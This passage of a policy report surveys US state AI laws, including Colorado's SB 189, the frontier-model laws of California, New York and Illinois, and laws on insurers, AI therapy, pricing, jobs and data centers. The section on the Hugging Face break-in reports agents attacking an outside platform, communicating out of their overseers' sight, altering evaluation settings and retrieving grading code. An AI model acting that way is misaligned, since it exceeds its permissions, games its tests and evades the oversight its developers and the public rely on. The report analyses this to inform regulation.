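| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; a defense for companies that find and fix violations | Attorney general; usually 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 |
| Start | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

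The new threshold matters less than it may seem. SB 189 applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, and the definition mentions ranking and scoring, so the résumé program is still covered. SB 189 differs from the old act when a loan officer sees a score and disregards it. The old act covered that case because the score could have changed the outcome, but SB 189 does not because the score did not affect the outcome.

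SB 189 could help victims of discrimination in one way. When they sue under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, the act divides fault between the software's developer and its deployer. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the state has shifted its focus from the technology to the outcomes it produces. That is a fair description of the rules on notice, correction and review. But "retreat" is the better word for the state's approach to discrimination itself, because nobody now has to check a system for bias before using it on people. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two fifths of one full-time post.

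The dispute is now over the attorney general's rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC and two other consumer groups wanted stronger rules. On 20 November the IAPP still expected the law to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's regulations on automated decisions under that state's privacy law.

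### Why the broad bills failed

Opponents usually cite cost. Virginia's bill would have cost AI developers nearly $30 million, according to National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025), though that figure does not show what any one company would have paid. In Colorado, Crenshaw complained as late as October 2026 that the state had published no estimate of its new rules' cost. The cost argument may be right, but two years of debate produced little evidence either way.

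The complaint about vagueness is stronger. A company had to guard against "reasonably foreseeable" risks of an unlawful effect, and lawyers can disagree about which risks are foreseeable and which effects are unlawful. The Colorado Technology Association also pointed out that people could not tell whether discrimination had caused a decision, and might therefore appeal every decision they disliked. But the chatbot laws require "reasonable measures" against harm, which is hardly more precise, and Oregon's passed almost unanimously. Bills seem to fail over vague wording only when someone powerful objects to it.

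Many organizations objected to SB 205 because it put duties on any employer, landlord, lender or school that used the software, as well as on whoever sold it. A deepfake law mostly threatens individuals, and a chatbot law threatens the companies that run chatbots. SB 205's long list of exemptions for banks, insurers and others suggests which industries were following the bill closely. Technology companies were divided, since Workday wanted a law and the Consumer Technology Association urged Governor Polis to reject this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

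Federal hostility to state AI laws explains less of the resistance to these bills than its prominence suggests. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted that Youngkin's veto fitted the Trump administration's stance against regulation, and Lowenstein Sandler lists an executive order against state AI laws among the pressures on Colorado. But in the spring of 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Polis had already voiced his reservations and Connecticut's governor had reportedly threatened a veto. In Colorado, the decision to replace the law and the working group's draft both came before xAI sued, though the lawsuit probably hurried the legislature.

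The nature of the harm matters too. CAID found that Colorado's successful AI bills tended to address well-defined harms with identifiable victims, and to build on existing law. Discrimination by software usually shows up only when someone compares thousands of decisions. Mobley had more than 100 rejections before he sued, and he still has to prove that the software was the reason. At a hearing, a rejection letter does not show harm as clearly as a parent's description of a fake nude picture of a daughter. Even so, Colorado restricted insurers' use of data in 2021, and Illinois acted on employers. Both bills named one kind of business, while the failed ones tried to cover nearly all of them.

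Civil rights groups reject the argument that the failures show a lack of need. Consumer advocates told The Colorado Sun in 2024 that AI was already discriminating in background checks, résumé screening and car insurance prices. They also dispute that existing law is enough, because people can't use a right to sue if they don't know software judged them. Scherer called weak notice rules "the overarching No. 1 problem" with the 2024 bills. That may explain why the ACLU of Colorado could support SB 189, which keeps notice and human review.

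The abandoned impact assessments were not quite what these groups had wanted either. Scherer objected that a company would be assessing itself, and he preferred audits by an independent third party. But the assessments would at least have required someone to ask whether a system treated groups of people differently. From January, rejected applicants in Colorado can find out that a program ranked them and can ask a person to review the decision. They will still need a lawsuit or an investigation by the attorney general to learn whether the program ranks women or older applicants lower.

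## Frontier models and catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law meant to keep a frontier model from causing a catastrophe. All three laws passed within a ten-month period, after few attempts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, gives five examples of such state bills, three of which are now law. The other two came from Michigan and Massachusetts. Five examples are too few to estimate a passage rate, but the broad discrimination bills fared far worse.

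The success of deepfake and chatbot bills gave little reason to expect that frontier laws would pass, because no victims could testify about a catastrophe that had not happened and legislators had no older offense to extend. But the frontier laws put their main duties on a small number of companies, and the leading ones were already doing much of what the laws require.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

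SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made the developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down completely and a yearly outside audit, and the attorney general could have sued them. Newsom thought the bill was too broad and poorly matched to risk, according to CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025).

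After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, then rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to carry out the group's recommendations. A California Assembly committee analysis called the new version "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". It left out the outside audits that the group had recommended.

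Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative in Michigan, had already introduced a bill on AI safety and transparency, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that summer.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion calculations. The total includes later training, so a model built with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and refined with another 3 × 10²⁵ would qualify. A frontier developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before counts as "large" and has more duties.

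Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
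- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes many harms. If 60 teenagers in different towns killed themselves after months of talking to chatbots, their deaths would not count, because they would not be a single incident. A cyberattack that criminals directed themselves, using a model as a tool, also seems to be excluded, although the legislature's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a concern. A fall in share prices does not count as damage.

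Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes when it finds them, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally. Leading companies had already published similar documents voluntarily. California's legislators acknowledged this in their findings but thought that not all developers reported consistently enough. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) refers to such documents as frontier safety policies and notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for something similar.

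SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for a company's framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework, so a company that promises little has little risk of a penalty for breaking it. The company must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken its promises unnoticed.

With each new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators took part. Normally every three months, they also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Officials could learn about dangerous unreleased systems from these summaries.

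*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three define a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk the same way. The differences in the table come from the statutes, including the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

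| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amendments in March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
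| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration and fee for large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed yearly |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; also the attorney general |

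The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the main penalty clause in each law applies only to large ones.

The attorney general brings the penalty cases in all three states, and none of the laws gives injured members of the public a new right to sue. The public will also learn little from the incident reports, because they are exempt from public records laws and the agencies will publish only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

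### How the text moved from state to state

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill than SB 53 in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", with penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one.

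Governor Kathy Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that New York's RAISE Act would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she had threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced its whole text with California's law. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, negotiated a compromise. Hochul signed the original bill in December, and legislators amended it the next year.

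The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, dropped distilled models from the law's coverage and cut the penalties by 90%. They made the law stricter in one respect by lowering the harm threshold from 100 casualties to more than 50. Bores also kept the 72-hour deadline. The negotiations added the registration rule, the fee and the new office's power to require more reporting. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendments removed the original audit and whistleblower rules, but MultiState says legislators had already taken both out in an earlier version.

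The copying is easy to see in the legislative findings. Each of New York's ten findings follows one of California's sixteen. California declared that AI could bring advances in "medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate science". New York lists medicine, "wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate modeling", though it has far fewer wildfires. New York left out the finding that praises whistleblower protections, which its law does not include.

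The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says that the state's SB 315 follows the California and New York laws. An earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly had repeated the findings of California's SB 53 almost word for word, with "General Assembly" in place of "Legislature". SB 315 takes its definitions and whistleblower rules from California, and its 72-hour deadline, registration, fee and higher penalty for repeat violations from New York. Its audit clause resembles the one New York dropped.

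Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53 both include an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) overstates what Illinois added when it describes the channel as going beyond California's approach. California's whistleblower protections are stronger in that they let a court award legal fees to an employee who wins and make the company prove that it had other reasons for punishing them.

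Unlike the templates for discrimination and chatbot bills, the text for frontier-model bills came from a statute, SB 53, that one governor had already signed. A second governor then pressed her legislature to adopt it. Companies still influenced the text indirectly, because SB 53 made their voluntary practice a legal duty.

### Why OpenAI backed the Illinois bill

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate the safety of frontier models. By 2026 it supported SB 315, even though the bill went further than California's law. The company's plan for a federal law helps explain the change.

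On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint calling for "reverse federalism", according to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review for the Institute for Security and Technology. Under this approach, Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law instead of overriding them and starting again. Illinois legislators had finished work on SB 315 only days earlier (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

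If Congress is going to copy the states, a company has good reason to want the states to agree on wording it can accept. OpenAI already had to meet most of SB 315's requirements in California, so a third state with similar wording added little work and made Congress more likely to use that wording as a model. SB 315 also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal standard, as long as that standard also requires independent audits.

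Illinois legislators could have chosen a bill more favorable to developers. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. SB 315 contains no such protection and does not change a developer's liability under other laws.

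### Auditors and verifiers

From 2028, SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's framework and disclosure requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, but does not have to decide whether the model is safe. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly describes the audits as checking companies against their own standards.

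The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on site. The developer then publishes the report with redactions.

It is unclear who will do these audits, which must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" that barely exist for frontier AI. Other states have started to build a profession of AI checkers, often called independent verification organizations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) lists several of the laws. California's SB 813, from September 2026, lets organizations win official recognition by showing expertise and independence, but no company has to use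 them. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut's pilot program, part of an omnibus law of May 2026 that the paper lists as HB 5222, lets the state select up to five verifiers. Virginia's HB 797 only provides for a study of the idea, and an Ohio bill would offer a voluntary license.

Ideas from these laws have also reached Congress in a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, under which federally licensed verifiers would assess large developers every six months. Currently, the companies decide what outside evaluators see and how much time they get. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their labs with access much like an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report disputes over what those evaluators may publish, and worry that this arrangement will make it normal for developers to set the terms. They want verifiers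 to assess everyday uses, such as screening job applicants, as well as catastrophic risk.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*.

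California's was the only one of the three frameworks for frontier models that companies already had to follow. New York's law was not yet in force, and the framework duty in Illinois was more than a year away. SB 53 requires a company to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
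- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The break-in had no known casualties and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the last kind could apply. The secret message board might count as deception. SB 53 excludes behavior that a test was designed to elicit, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not evasion of its own monitoring. OpenAI could still argue that the agents deceived nobody or that catastrophic risk did not materially increase. The case for reporting the events of 19 July is stronger, because the agents interfered with OpenAI's own systems that day.

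The law's main weakness here is its treatment of near misses. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the three behaviors in the definition of catastrophic risk, and hundreds of agents appear to have carried one out. Because the damage was far below the threshold, the attack itself did not trigger a report. The New York and Illinois definitions would give the same result, though those states set a shorter reporting deadline. The European code of practice treats serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category with a five-day reporting deadline, as Zhang and colleagues explain. OpenAI reported an incident, apparently this one, to the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The institute also notes recent assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events, but it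 finds important gaps in the European reporting duty too.

The break-in could not have prompted most of the state laws described here. California, New York, Virginia and Connecticut had acted months earlier. Illinois legislators had passed SB 315 in May, although Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

California's two laws on verifiers and auditors came after the break-in, in September, but legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the break-in can at most have helped them through their final votes. Kalkar and colleagues do say that a series of breaches by AI agents in 2026 had increased calls for outside checks. Most legislatures had adjourned by July, so their first full chance to respond will come in the 2027 sessions. Texas legislators have already begun to file bills for theirs.

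The state's executive branch moved faster. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

### Disclosure before prohibition

The frontier laws respond to a harm that legislators think is unlikely or distant but extremely severe. California's findings refer to "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", and rely on an expert report and committee testimony. They cite no disaster that has already happened. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic state senator who sponsored SB 315, wanted safeguards "in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

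Legislators who are unsure how likely a disaster is can reasonably start by making companies reveal what they know. Disclosure imposes little burden and could show whether stronger rules are necessary. California's legislature took this view when it wrote that models from smaller companies might become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Disclosure was also what the governors would accept. Newsom vetoed a bill that included a duty to prevent harm, and Hochul insisted on removing a ban on dangerous releases that New York's legislature had passed. The laws are therefore better evidence of what governors would sign than of how much danger legislators see.

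Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors stronger AI rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that New York's original bill was the better model because it would have given the public recourse against companies that fail to protect it. This is a strong objection, because a company could publish a frank assessment that its new model might help someone make a biological weapon and still release it without breaking SB 53, if its framework allowed this. Defenders can answer that publicity, investors and ordinary negligence suits would punish such a release, but the punishment would probably come after the harm.

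The group also complained that SB 53 cannot keep up with the technology. From 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. New York has partly solved this by letting its new office write rules and consider further reporting requirements.

Other critics think even these laws go too far. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the free-market R Street Institute, describes the spread of state mandates as a disease and accuses some states of combining frontier rules with child-safety rules to get around President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Zhang and colleagues point out that state AI laws generally stay in force unless Congress acts.

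The threshold for coverage has drawn a more technical criticism. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a threshold set too broadly puts needless rules on fairly harmless models. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations will do this over time, as computing gets cheaper and ordinary models pass it. It can also miss dangerous models, because a distilled model may keep much of the ability of the model it imitates while using far less computing power. New York dropped its rule on distilled models to match California.

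Writing for AEI, Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that the risks in the industries that use AI matter as much as those of frontier models, and that developers cannot manage them alone. A hospital or a bank can do serious harm with a model far below the threshold. State legislators have mostly acted as if they agreed, since most laws on MultiState's 2025 list of laws regulating AI companies cover a single line of business.

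## Insurers, licensed professions, prices, jobs and data centers

State agencies regulated insurers, therapists and power companies long before there were AI bills. Legislators can add a clause on AI to rules those agencies already enforce, which is much easier than writing a law that covers every company that uses software. Some of these clauses have passed with no votes against them.

### Health insurance

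Before an insurer pays for a scan or an operation, it often checks whether the patient needs it. The industry calls this utilization review, or prior authorization when it happens before treatment. For years, insurers have used software to approve requests, but the new laws deal mainly with software that refuses them.

Under Maryland's HB 820, in force since October 2025, an AI or other software tool "may not deny, delay, or modify health care services", according to the codified text on Counsel Stack. The tool must rely on the patient's own clinical record, not only on data about groups of patients, and the state insurance commissioner may inspect it. The House of Delegates passed the bill 135 to 0 and the Senate 47 to 0 (Maryland General Assembly, *Health Insurance*, 2025).

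Nebraska's LB 77, which passed 46 to 2, provides that an algorithm "shall not be the sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity (Counsel Stack's *Nebraska Statutes § 44-5443* (2026)). Arizona and Texas passed similar laws in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

In these laws, legislators assume that software will judge a patient by what similar patients usually need, and that nobody will read the patient's file before the insurer sends a refusal. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, describes pending class actions in which patients make much the same complaint. It also cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, in which 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks that included prior authorization.

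But these laws grew out of a dispute over prior authorization that is older than AI. At the hearing on Nebraska's LB 77, a speaker said that 94% of physicians thought prior authorization delayed necessary care (Nebraska Legislature, 2025). The bill set deadlines for insurers and exempted emergencies from prior authorization, and its rule on AI was one of many provisions. Iowa's HF 2635 of 2026 is similar. It lets software do the first review of a request but not serve as the sole basis for refusing it. The legislature approved it unanimously, with the state medical society's support, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Health insurance legislation signed into law by Iowa Gov. Kim Reynolds*. The votes for these bills are probably better evidence of legislators' views on insurers than of their views on AI.

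The 2026 laws are hard to count. Brennen found at least six by July. *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), from the law and consulting firm Manatt Health, lists six from 45 bills, and RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven. The lists only partly overlap and together name nine states: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Minnesota, Utah and Washington. The Illinois and Indiana laws address downcoding, in which an insurer changes a claim to a cheaper billing code and pays the doctor less.

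A clinician who approves a long list of refusals without reading them could technically comply with some of these laws. KFF describes a federal case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk without reviewing them individually, though the case may not have involved AI. Washington's law makes this harder to hide by requiring insurers to report every year on refusals in which AI played a part.

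### Licensed professions

States decide who may call themselves a therapist, a nurse or a lawyer, and some have applied the same rules to AI. Illinois's HB 1806 of 2025 allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. Even under a licensed therapist's supervision, AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent treatment decisions or detect emotions, according to Baker Donelson's *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health*. Nevada's AB 406, from the same year, bars AI from providing mental health care and stops schools from using it for counselors' core work. Therapists may still use it for administrative support.

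Tennessee's SB 1580, signed on 1 April 2026, bars AI developers and deployers from advertising that a system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional", and people can sue over violations (LexBlog, 2026). A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection act. Idaho's companion chatbot law has a similar clause.

Tennessee's law treats deception as the danger. A company could comply by removing the word "therapist" from its advertisements without changing the product. Illinois treats the treatment itself as unsafe unless a licensed person is in charge, so a disclaimer is not enough. MultiState lists a third approach, Utah's HB 452, which permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human and restricts what they do with users' data.

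Colorado and Maine followed Illinois in banning AI therapy in 2026. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), the bans rest largely on states' power to license therapists. Manatt counted 46 bills on AI in clinical care from 27 states, six of which enacted a total of seven laws.

That power is limited because Illinois defines therapeutic communication as happening in "a clinical or professional setting". Someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce is probably not in such a setting, though far more people use AI that way than sign up for a product sold as therapy.

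Pennsylvania is testing how much a state can do without a new AI law. In May 2026 it sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after a chatbot allegedly presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up Pennsylvania license number. The state argues under its Medical Practice Act that the company practiced medicine without a license, and it is seeking an order to stop the practice without first having to prove an injury. If Pennsylvania wins, other states may find that their existing laws cover the worst cases.

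Professions also gain from keeping competitors out. A nurses' union sponsored California's AB 1979, which keeps clinical decisions with licensed people, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that the same package bars lawyers from handing core work such as drafting briefs to AI. That rule guards against briefs full of invented cases, which do real harm, but it also gives lawyers more hours to bill. The text of a bill rarely shows which consideration mattered more to its sponsor.

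### Prices

Maryland's Protection From Predatory Pricing Act, HB 895, is the first state ban on surveillance pricing, the use of a shopper's personal data to decide what that shopper pays. Governor Wes Moore signed it on 28 April 2026. Since October, it has barred certain food retailers and delivery services from using personal data or dynamic pricing "to set a higher price for a specific consumer" (Venable, *Maryland Leads Wave of State Surveillance Pricing Regulation*, 2026).

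The assumed harm is that a store learns from its app that a customer always buys a particular baby formula and raises the price for that customer alone. It's unclear whether grocery stores do this. Critics argue that nobody has observed the harm in markets as competitive as groceries, according to DLA Piper (2026). But legislators had seen stores experiment with electronic shelf labels, which allow quick price changes, and voters were already worried about the cost of food. MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way* describes surveillance pricing as a campaign issue before the midterms.

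The typical exemptions may also defeat the bills' purpose. Most prohibit using personal data to raise a price but allow loyalty programs and widely available discounts. A store that wants to charge one customer $5 and another $4 can set the price at $5 and send the second customer a $1 coupon. BCLP's *Maryland Gets Crabby with Surveillance Pricing* (2026) gives separate reasons for doubting that Maryland's act will amount to a ban in practice.

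MultiState counted over 100 pricing-related bills in 2026, while DLA Piper counted more than 40 dynamic pricing bills. The counts probably differ because people use "surveillance", "dynamic" and "algorithmic" pricing almost interchangeably. Brennen reports that Connecticut and Nebraska also enacted pricing laws. Connecticut's law requires all retailers to label prices that an automated system has raised using personal data. New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June, leaving the decision to the governor.

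Two 2025 laws, California's AB 325 and a New York law on rents, extend existing antitrust law to competitors who set prices through shared software, which is close to ordinary price-fixing.

### Jobs

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, applies the insurance rule to employers, who may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person has to corroborate the decision with other information. Tobey and colleagues point to an unusual clause that bars employers from using software to predict and "take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". The bill seems to be aimed at managers who let a program watch the staff and then do what it recommends.

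The politics were quite different from those of insurance. The state Senate first passed SB 947 by 28 votes to 10, according to a press release from the senator who introduced it. Unions sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and potential penalties (Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)). Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025. The new version allowed customer reviews as supporting evidence and dropped a requirement to give workers advance notice, which the state's privacy regulations already covered (MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026)). Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026.

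Bills on job losses have done worse. At least seven states considered making employers disclose layoffs or hiring changes caused by AI, according to LexisNexis (2026), and Connecticut was the first of them to enact such a measure, in its CART Act. California followed in September with SB 951. Both measures add to the notices that employers already send before mass layoffs. Connecticut asks only whether the cuts are "related" to AI or other technological change (Nixon Peabody's *Connecticut’s new AI legislation* (2026)), while California asks for more detail when AI wholly or substantially caused them. In both states the employer decides whether AI was a cause, and few companies will want to say that it was.

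MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* found that most proposals would study job losses from AI, and that the tougher ones had stalled by August. Mississippi legislators proposed a tax of up to $10,000 for each job lost to AI, and New York legislators proposed one too, but neither bill got far. New Jersey's pending bill combines penalties of $3,000 per worker with tax credits of up to $750,000 for firms that keep their headcount. New York's legislature passed a bill requiring larger businesses to report each year how many people they had replaced with AI, and it was awaiting the governor's decision in August.

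### Data centers

For about 15 years, state laws on data centers did little except grant them tax breaks. Brennen counted 37 data center laws in 2025 and 28 by 1 July 2026, about the same pace as the year before, but many of the new laws give states more control over how data centers are built and run.

Oklahoma's Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act addresses a common worry about data centers. A utility may build a power line and substation for one very large customer and recover the cost over decades. If the customer leaves after five years, households pay the rest. The act requires utilities to set special rates for very large users, covering costs "that may remain unrecovered if the customer departs the system". Alabama now requires its Public Service Commission to review large power contracts, Idaho limits where data centers may buy cooling water, and Washington and Maine have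 cut back tax breaks.

Legislators in Maine and New York also passed temporary bans on new data centers. Maine's governor vetoed the ban there, and New York's had not yet acted in July. On 3 November 2026, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, the most on record, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026).

The data center laws have little to do with what AI does. A data center for streaming video would use power and water in the same way. Trackers that include these laws in their AI totals are counting laws about a dispute over electricity bills, although the AI boom caused that dispute.

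### How much an existing regulator explains

The two parties have backed laws on insurers, licensed professions and data centers fairly evenly. The insurance laws passed almost unanimously under both Democratic and Republican legislatures. Republican-led Tennessee and Idaho restricted AI therapists, as did Democratic-led Illinois and Maine. Brennen found that 2026 was the first year in which states led by either party put new restrictions on data centers. Part of the reason may be that President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws left data center infrastructure to the states. Pricing laws have come mainly from Democratic states, with Nebraska as the exception. Only Democratic states have passed the rules on dismissals and layoff notices.

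| Field | Bills in 2026 | Laws in 2026 | Who could already enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' use of AI (Manatt) | 45 | 6 | Insurance departments |
| AI in clinical care (Manatt) | 46 | 7 | Licensing authorities |
| Pricing (MultiState for bills, Brennen and Venable for laws) | Over 100 | At least 3 | Attorneys general, under consumer law |
| Layoff disclosure (LexisNexis, Xinhua) | Bills in at least seven states | 2 | Labor departments |
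| Data centers (Brennen, to 1 July) | No count | 28 | Utility commissions |

A natural explanation for the bipartisan laws seems to be that an existing regulator already knew the companies and collected reports from them. In the version of HB 820 on the Maryland General Assembly's site, the House added AI to a quarterly report on refusals that insurers were already filing. Enforcement still costs money. The Nebraska Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (2025) estimated that all of LB 77 would cost about $543,000 a year, partly offset by $500,000 in revenue.

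But the explanation fails for jobs, since labor departments already receive layoff notices and most bills to add a question about AI to them still stalled. The explanation also works poorly for prices, because no agency sets the price of groceries and Maryland acted anyway. Bills with a ready regulator don't pass especially often either. Six of 45 insurance bills (13%) and seven of 46 clinical bills (15%) became law, only a little above the 12% for all AI bills in 2025. Counting all nine states on the two insurance lists would raise the insurance rate to 20%, if all nine laws were among Manatt's 45 bills.

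A regulator can make a bill unnecessary. At least 25 states have issued guidance to insurers, based on a 2023 model from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, without a new statute.

How much the regulated companies stand to lose probably matters more. Many insurers had pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review refusals made on clinical grounds, and federal rules already required this for Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans. In *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act Signed Into Law*, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska praised its own work with hospitals and doctors on LB 77. Employers had made no similar promise about dismissals, and they fought SB 947. The frontier AI laws, much like the insurance laws, passed by requiring what the leading companies already did.

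The regulator matters more after a bill passes, because a commissioner who can inspect the software may find a problem that no patient could. But federal law exempts employers' self-funded health plans from most state insurance rules, and most workers with coverage through a job are in such plans.

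## How much of the text is copied

Many state AI bills started from text that someone else wrote. Workday wrote a draft bill on hiring software, Public Citizen offers model bills on deepfakes, six chatbot bills shared a template that nobody has claimed, and New York took most of its frontier law from California. Reporters and lawyers found these cases by reading particular bills closely, but measuring how common copying is requires comparing the wording of a large collection of bills.

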